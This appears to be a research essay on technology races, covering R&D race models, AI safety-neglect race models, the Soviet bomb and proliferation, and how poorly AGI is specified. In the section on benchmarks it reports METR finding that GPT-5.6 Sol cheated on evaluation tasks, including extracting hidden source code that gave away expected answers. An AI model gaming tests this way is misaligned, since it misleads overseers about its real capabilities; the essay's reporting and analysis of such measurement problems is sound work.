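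Grossman and Shapiro's result is compatible with Hussain's finding that doubt always reduces effort, because the comparisons differ. Hussain compares a project that may be infeasible with one that is certainly feasible and therefore better on average. Grossman and Shapiro hold the average difficulty fixed, so their result reflects only the value of being able to stop. That value depends on when bad news arrives, and they show that adding further risk can make a project worse if it delays the news. Ulam's calculations for the Super were valuable because they brought the bad news early.

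Grossman and Shapiro's model includes no rival firms, but they thought competition could strengthen or weaken the tendency for effort to rise over time, depending on whether a firm that fell behind worked harder or gave up.

### Trying several routes at once

A sponsor who knows that the goal is attainable but not which approach will work best can pursue several approaches in parallel. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to do this when it wants a large technical advance, has considerable doubt about which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

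In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reworks an example that Nelson published in 1961. The air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being the better type, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The table gives the expected results of building different numbers of prototypes.

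| Plan | Chance of finding a design of the better type | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 |

With four prototypes, the chance of finding a better design is 1 − 0.6⁴, because the plan fails only if all four turn out badly. Building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one. Nelson valued a month's delay at $1 million, which makes three the best number. If a month is worth more than about $2.2 million, as it easily could be in a race, four is better than three. Scherer's addition, in the last row, is the cheapest plan, because the air force builds another prototype only if the previous one turns out badly. It is also the slowest, so it suits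 a sponsor with no rival to fear.

The number of paths needed rises steeply as each path's chance of success falls. Six paths give a 95% chance of at least one success if each has a 40% chance, but it takes about sixty if each has a 5% chance. Scherer found that the cheapest way to spread such a search over six periods was to start with six projects and finish with seventeen, since an early success would make the later ones unnecessary.

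All these calculations assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, and the specification of the problem matters most to whether that assumption holds. Suppose four routes depend on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each route has an 80% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none will work. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 50%, instead of the 87% it would be if the routes were independent. Even a hundred routes would not raise it above 50%. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes to fissile material were a good hedge because nobody seriously doubted the physics they shared.

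### When a small lead is enough

In a race where past work counts, a follower may see no point in continuing. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a case in which even a tiny head start ends the competition. In their case, the chance of success rises with experience, each firm can see how much experience the other has, and the leader can always stay ahead by continuing to work. The prize is large enough to support one firm but not two.

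The follower then reasons backwards from what would happen if both firms kept going. The leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. The follower, still a little behind, would then expect to lose money by continuing and would have to leave. Since it can foresee this, it should leave now and save its money. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the follower can drop out even though it might have won by luck.

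Competition returns if the follower can overtake. A breakthrough at an intermediate stage can put the less experienced firm ahead. Secrecy can also let the follower overtake. In a second version of the model, each firm moves forward zero, one or two steps at a time and sees its rival's latest move only after making its own. Moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. Near the end of the race, firms that are level work at full speed, a firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, and a firm two steps behind drops out.

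A lead should last longest on a well-specified problem, where progress means completing known steps and rivals can compare their positions. On a poorly specified problem, a late starter with a new idea may overtake a leader who has spent years on the wrong one. This gives weaker competitors a reason to stay in the race if they still believe the problem can be solved.

### How many enter, and how fast they go

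The models give fairly similar results about speed. Competitors work harder and keep working after a failure when they are confident that the problem can be solved, and trying several approaches in parallel saves more time when they already share a sound theory. The main exception is Grossman and Shapiro's result that uncertainty about how much work a project requires can make it more attractive, if the firm can find out early and stop when the project would take too much.

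Hussain's model and Fudenberg and colleagues' model differ on how uncertainty affects concentration. In Hussain's, firms pay a fixed cost to enter, and more enter as long as they expect to recover it. If the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 10, five firms enter when all of them are sure of a solution, and three enter when they put the chance at 50%. Below 30%, fewer than two enter. Doubt therefore reduces the number of competitors in Hussain's model, whereas in Fudenberg and colleagues' model the leader can keep others out because the path is clear.

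Hussain also assumes that entry costs the same however well firms understand the problem. In practice, a clear specification may reveal that success needs enormous factories, while researchers can often explore a vague problem with a small staff. Under Hussain's formula, only two firms enter if entry costs 30, even when a solution is certain, but five enter if it costs 5 and they believe a solution is 50% likely. In that case, the better-specified race has fewer competitors. Predicting the number of competitors therefore requires knowing the cost of entry and how secure a lead would be, as well as the specification.

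Most of these results also depend on the winner taking nearly everything. A country that builds a weapon second may still gain much of the weapon's value, so a rival's lead should deter that country less than it deters a firm seeking a patent.

### Not knowing how far rivals have got

Uncertainty about rivals is separate from uncertainty about the problem. In 1942 the Allies were confident that an atomic bomb was possible but did not know how close Germany was to having one. Two laboratories could also know everything about each other's work without knowing whether the problem they were both working on could be solved.

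In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled rivals who can go faster by neglecting safety. They had AI in mind but thought the model could apply to other technologies. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its technology has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

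A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The following chances of disaster come from their formulas.

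| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners will help it win or only add risk. A team that knows it is weak can see that its only hope of winning is to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because any higher level would tempt its rival to overtake it by taking more risk. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the last row, where skill matters less than risk-taking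 and enmity is moderate.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly in the position of not knowing their own team's capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. On this view, people who specified the problem more clearly would also show each team how strong it was, and so remove ignorance that had kept everyone careful.

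### When revealing capabilities makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and each one's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

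e^(mk₁) ÷ [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where m is the race's "decisiveness". If a state leads by 0.2 in performance, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect decisiveness with how well states understand the research. When they know how effort leads to success, m is high, and when they must search among many untested ideas, it is low.

The race generally becomes more dangerous as decisiveness increases, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, since the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks, but states that discover they are close may abandon precautions to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, openness makes the race safer because cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, even against a close rival.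 When decisiveness is high, the extra risk-taking between close rivals outweighs the restraint between unequal ones, so openness makes the race more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness switches from safer to more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. The race is still at least as safe when states don't know their own capabilities as when each privately knows its own.

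Historical cases illustrate the model. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States, now aware it was narrowly behind, hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, not knowing they were behind, did not respond with programmes of their own. These cases are evidence about how hard states competed, but much weaker evidence about safety, which the model is meant to explain.

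Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive between 1939 and 1942, as estimates of the critical mass converged. American scientists stopped publishing and the government began to spend heavily, which fits this argument. But the estimates converged less than the argument requires, since Groves's scientists were still unsure of the critical mass by a factor of ten in October 1942.

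*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states with risky technologies, looks more closely at the weaker competitor. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the gap between them is large, the weaker state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, it will gamble to get ahead, and helping it catch up can then reduce the danger to everyone.

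In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each of the two states has a fixed research budget and cannot leave the race. Both know how decisive the race is and are certain that one of them will succeed, so the model leaves out the effect that Choi described. A state that displays its capability shows its rivals how far ahead it is, but it may also show them that the problem can be solved. Rivals already know this if the problem is well specified, but if they doubt it, a demonstration meant to discourage them could bring new competitors into the race.

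## Why did so few states follow once the atomic bomb had been shown to work?

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, although the world has known since August 1945 that they work. The bombing of Hiroshima encouraged other governments in the way Choi described, and six days later the United States published an account of how it had made the bomb. Most governments still never tried to build one. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

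### What the Smyth Report gave away

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the official account of the bomb project, and the army released it on 12 August 1945, before Japan had surrendered. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein explains this unusual decision by saying that the scientists wanted voters to have the facts, while the military wanted to limit what anyone from the project could say in public. The historian Michael Gordin said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that Smyth could include only what a well-equipped laboratory could find out for itself within one or two years.

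Groves kept the details secret but let Smyth publish the outline, including which methods of making fissile material had worked, because he thought people would soon learn that much from the newspapers. Critics objected at the time that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who started with the right method would work out the details along the way. Their objection had some merit, because Smyth's readers could avoid much of the uncertainty that had led the Manhattan Project to fund several methods at once.

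Soviet translators quickly produced a careful Russian edition of the Smyth Report. They worked mainly from the version that Princeton University Press published in September, but restored a sentence from the army's first printing that the Princeton version had left out. The sentence mentioned an unforeseen problem that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Gordin adds that public sources gave Soviet planners most of what they needed to lay out an industry, such as how many plants to build and the order of the processes.

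### The Soviet bomb

Soviet physicists already thought a bomb was plausible before Hiroshima. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says that two of them used Peierls's published formula to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms before the German invasion of June 1941. That October, a spy in London sent Moscow the MAUD committee's report. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and it still employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945.

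On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

The Soviet government held a good specification for almost four years before it made a serious effort to build the bomb. Hiroshima confirmed the specification, but it also showed that a rival had a weapon the Soviet Union lacked, and the end of the war freed people and materials. All this happened within a few weeks, so it is hard to say how much the proof alone influenced Stalin's decision.

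About half of the 600,000 were mining uranium or looking for it. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get enough, since Groves had brought 97% of the world's known uranium under American and British control. The shortage eased in 1946, when prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, had first promised a bomb in 1947. His team tested one on 29 August 1949.

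### Why the test surprised the Americans

Kurchatov was two years behind his own schedule, but most American forecasters had expected him to take even longer. Gordin collected their predictions, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of American intelligence.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate | Autumn 1945 | Spring 1948 |
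| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably nearer 1965 |
| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| US intelligence | December 1947 | Not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

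The CIA issued its last forecast five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director later told Congress that an error of "a few months" was no surprise, but he was measuring the error from the earliest date in the forecast rather than the most probable one.

The analysts' main mistake was to trust pre-war geological surveys of Soviet uranium reserves. From early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union about thirty tons a month of a purified metal used in making uranium. The entire United States produced three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied a far larger programme than the known reserves could support, but the analysts concluded that the programme was going badly. Steury also faults them for basing their timetable on the American programme without allowing for what the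 Soviets had gained from publications, spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work.

According to an American paper reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the Soviet leadership was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. This was probably true, because Kurchatov had promised a bomb for that year. But it was misleading, because a programme can be behind an ambitious schedule and still be further along than its rivals expect.

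Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles. The uranium shortage, the ruined factories and the needs of civilians did slow the Soviet programme, but Groves did not foresee how hard Stalin would push an exhausted economy to overcome them. Many forecasters never said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. The Americans knew exactly what it took to build the bomb but forecast poorly because they knew so little about the Soviet Union.

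### How much time did the spies save?

Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls that figure conservative. Gordin, however, says the Soviets would probably have built a bomb without espionage "in not much longer".

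The most valuable secret was that the gun method would not work with plutonium, which had led the Americans to turn to implosion in 1944. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, each told Moscow about both the problem and the switch. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so they could not yet have discovered the problem themselves. Fuchs also described the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied it.

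Much of the other stolen material was less useful. The documents were incomplete and often out of date, and none showed how large the factories had to be. Beria feared disinformation, so his staff checked everything repeatedly, and only a few laboratory heads had access to the documents.

Estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme two years are probably too high if the supply of uranium and plutonium set the date of the first test. A design finished in 1947 could not have been tested until there was enough plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This find may therefore have saved half as much time as people commonly credit to all the spies. But these savings can't simply be added or compared, because different parts of the programme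 went on at the same time.

### Designing a bomb from public sources

By the 1960s, American officials worried that any government could design a bomb. In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether they were right. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* reports that the laboratory hired three physicists just out of university, none of whom had worked on weapons. They had to design a nuclear weapon using unclassified information, and they finished in 1967. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

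The test covered only design. The physicists did not have to obtain fissile material, build anything or hide a factory from foreign intelligence. The result suggests that by the mid-1960s a lack of secret design information was not keeping most states from having a bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written information is not enough to make nuclear weapons, because the work also depends on tacit knowledge. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

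MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that people can lose this knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work of inventing them. The American government's experience in the 2000s supports this conclusion. It set out to renew an old warhead and found it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the people who knew how to make the material had retired or left. It recovered the ability after a delay of about a year.

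Tacit knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the small number of nuclear states. Britain began its own programme in 1947 with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took more than five years to test its first bomb, in October 1952. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order without that experience, although it spent far more freely and had stolen a design. Hands-on skill helped Britain, but the country still had to build reactors and factories.

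### Why later programmes took longer

According to an ISSF roundtable of international security scholars, the political scientist Jacques Hymans has disproved a common assumption about how quickly a state can build a bomb. The roundtable quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked at American weapons laboratories and wrote that a well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination could succeed in less than three years. Their claim fits the expectation that each new programme would be quicker than the last as scientific knowledge and nuclear equipment spread.

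In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, those in which national leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb.

| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to a first bomb (successful projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Six of the other seven later projects failed, and Hymans left the outcome of the seventh, Iran's, open. He argues that if technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the early projects should have struggled more than the later ones. He does not think money explains the difference either. Average income per person was lower at the start of the successful projects ($3,773 in 1990 dollars) than at the start of the unsuccessful ones ($5,520).

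Hymans argues that few states followed because most later projects were badly managed. In his account, the early projects succeeded because scientists and engineers could make technical decisions for themselves. Most later projects began in states where officials depended on a powerful leader and politicians could easily interfere, and these programmes did worse the harder their leaders pushed.

Iraq is the clearest example of mismanagement in *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012). Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked the leader of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and an expensive part cracked on its first test. Iraq spent about $1 billion over ten years and produced no weapons-grade uranium.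 Libya bought equipment from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

China looks like a counterexample, since it was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao when it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the experts from political interference. If the project had kept to its original schedule, the Cultural Revolution of 1966 would probably have wrecked it before the test. This account is plausible, but it weakens the claim that a country's institutions determine the result, because one unusual manager was enough to overcome them.

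The Soviet case is also hard to explain, because Beria ran the programme through fear. Its scientists told a story that he had drawn up a list of who would be shot or imprisoned if the test failed. Hymans, following Holloway, answers that Soviet physicists still controlled their technical work. If so, the important difference from Iraq was who made the technical decisions, not how frightened the scientists were.

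Hymans's income figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Iraq and Libya were rich from oil, which does not give a country experienced engineers or precision factories. He also counts a project as unsuccessful if a government closed it before it produced a weapon, even though some leaders may have stopped because of foreign pressure. Hymans thinks leaders usually lose interest because a programme is going badly, but with only ten later projects, a few doubtful cases could change the overall result.

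### Material, organisation and choice

Scarce fissile material is the simplest explanation for the small number of nuclear states. Producing it took most of the Manhattan Project's money and much of the Soviet programme's labour. Uranium ore turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, so Gordin's description of uranium as the "only bottleneck" needs some correction. The American and British near-monopoly on ore delayed the Soviet Union but didn't stop it. Enriched uranium and plutonium remain scarce because making them takes large plants and years of skilled work. This sets a high minimum price for a bomb, but it can't explain why programmes became slower after 1970, when more countries had reactors and could buy equipment abroad.

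Weak organisation fits that slowdown better. It also makes the shortage of material worse, because enrichment plants and reactors need thousands of people to work together for years. But it applies only to governments that tried to build a bomb, and some that were neither ignorant nor badly organised did not try. Canada took part in the Manhattan Project, had its own uranium and soon had reactors, but never launched a bomb programme. Japan and West Germany also became able to build a bomb and did not.

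Political choice best explains why such countries did not build the bomb. Many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and some leaders doubted that a weapon with such indiscriminate effects would be useful. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it diplomatically harder for them to change course. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised under the treaty not to build them. Hymans points out that the treaty's inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, so they cannot have caused most of the technical failures of weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. The treaty may still have slowed those programmes by forcing them to work in secret.

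Most of the states that could have built a bomb but didn't probably chose not to. Fissile material is hard to produce, which made that choice easier to keep, because a government that changed its mind would have needed years to make the material, and inspectors could look for the plants. Some of the governments that did try failed because of bad management.

Forecasters who looked mainly at technology misjudged how quickly other countries would build the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but fewer than ten did. During the 1990s most official American and Israeli estimates predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Groves had made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did. In both cases officials could judge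 the technical task much better than a foreign government's determination and competence.

### Does a public success spread a technology?

Publishing the bomb's specification spread knowledge widely, but few states went on to build weapons. Governments learned that a bomb was possible and which methods worked, but also that they would need an industry to use this knowledge. In Hussain's model of entry, certainty attracts more competitors while a high cost of entry keeps them out, and for the bomb the cost usually mattered more.

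Aircraft spread much faster than atomic bombs after a comparable demonstration. Wilbur Wright gave his first public flights in France in August 1908, and a year later more than twenty aircraft flew at a meeting in Reims. Their builders could buy the engines, wood and cloth they needed and put them together in a workshop. Several had been experimenting for years, so Wright's flights were not the only cause. Even so, the contrast suggests that once a technology has been publicly shown to work, the number of followers depends mainly on whether others want it and can get what they need to build it. A published specification keeps a technology in few hands only when it requires something that few can afford or obtain.

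## How well specified is the problem of building advanced AI?

As of November 2026, AI developers can specify much of their daily work but not its goal. They know how to train a model and roughly how much more computation will reduce its prediction error, and they can score the model on thousands of tasks. But they do not agree on what AGI is, and no theory predicts how much computation it would take. Smyth could publish an outline of the atomic bomb in 1945 because the Manhattan Project had already built one, but nobody could write such an outline for AGI today, even with access to every laboratory's secrets.

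### What would count as AGI?

Proposed definitions of AGI measure quite different things. The table compares five. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes four of them in a longer list: those from OpenAI, the software engineer François Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The fifth is a scoring framework described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

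| Definition | What AGI would be | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people | Which work counts, and who judges it |
| Chollet, 2019 and 2024 | A system that efficiently learns skills outside its training; it has arrived when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI | How long people must fail to devise one |
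| Marcus, 2022 | One system that succeeds at three of five set tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar home | Whether three tasks show general ability |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | A series of levels for depth and breadth of performance, like the levels for driverless cars | Which level matters |
| Scoring framework | 100% on a set of human cognitive abilities | How much weight each ability deserves |

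The scoring framework gives 27% to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, its 2025 successor. These scores don't measure how much of the work developers have done, because GPT-5's worst weaknesses, such as its lack of long-term memory, may be much harder to fix than those already dealt with.

A definition of AGI can also be clear but fail to capture how capable a system is. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but a company might earn that much from a very good office assistant, or lose money on a machine that reasoned better than any scientist.

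*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that researchers should give up the goal and pursue many specific ones instead. Its main scientific objection is that a vague goal undermines experiments, because researchers can read almost any result as progress towards AGI if nobody has said beforehand what would count against that claim. The paper also argues that the term now carries too much hype for better definitions to help. This is good advice for a research community choosing its aims, but it applies less to companies that want more capable systems and use "AGI" loosely for whatever they end up building.

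The goal is also changing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman increasingly prefers to speak of superintelligence, and that Microsoft has adopted its own version of that goal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and reports that several companies are already trying to build it. This definition doesn't specify how much better AI must be to qualify. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, aimed throughout at an atomic bomb, and the Trinity test showed that it had built one.

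### One model, several scores

Even an agreed test can produce very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which players must work out the rules and the aim without instructions. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried it on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

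The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points above its best result on the standard one. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness was 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

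Both of Astra's scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize did not claim that either score showed AGI, and it had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most situations in life do not.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had a worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long skilled people need for the same task. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did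 with such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider spread than the factor of ten that horrified Groves in 1942. Groves's physicists all meant the same thing by critical mass, so better experiments could bring their estimates together. Sol's figures differ depending on whether a stolen answer counts, which repeating the tests would not settle. METR called none of the three figures robust, but it still judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of rival models.

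Tests that look more like paid work give much lower scores. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which sets long tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them and Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. The tasks were written by start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have some interest in low scores. The models' safety filters also lowered the results. Even allowing for both factors, the same model scored near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another within about two months.

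METR has been trying to close this gap. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which are much longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. In one, the models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

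Companies' own records show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, estimates how often AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) complete real research work at the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

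In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, by a margin that grows every month. He is right that there is a large gap between benchmark results and practical ability. Whether the gap is growing is harder to tell, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate overstates the agents' ability if researchers give them only tasks that suit them, and it understates their progress if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve.

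### What scaling laws predict

AI has no governing theory comparable to the theory of fission. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so in principle researchers could analyse it exactly. In practice, it has too many parameters and its training data are too messy. Fusion physicists had much the same trouble with plasmas. AI researchers therefore advance mainly by experiment, and few of their findings hold under conditions very different from those they tested. Nguyen contrasts this with gravity, which works the same way on a falling stone and on the Moon.

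Scaling laws are the nearest thing to an exception. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one), N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

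For a model with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of data (D), the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.936. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, which is roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If developers make both the model and the data ten times larger, training takes a hundred times as much compute and the error falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or 1.814. This halves the part of the error that developers can remove, and raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%.

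A formula that forecasts a model's prediction error is valuable to anyone who has to pay for a training run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the formula doesn't show whether a lower error will let the model find a bug or plan an experiment. This is especially hard to guess for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and nobody can work out the accuracy of the steps from the prediction error.

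The law's numbers have also needed correction. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed one four times its size trained with about the same compute. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the coefficients in the Hoffmann team's formula fit the team's own data poorly, and published new ones. Like the errors in early estimates of critical mass, these errors affected the numbers but not the general form of the relation.

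Since 2024 developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason for longer before answering. The formula accounts for neither method. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction. A sponsor now has to ask how much computation to use for training and answering, and how many checkable problems exist for the skill in question.

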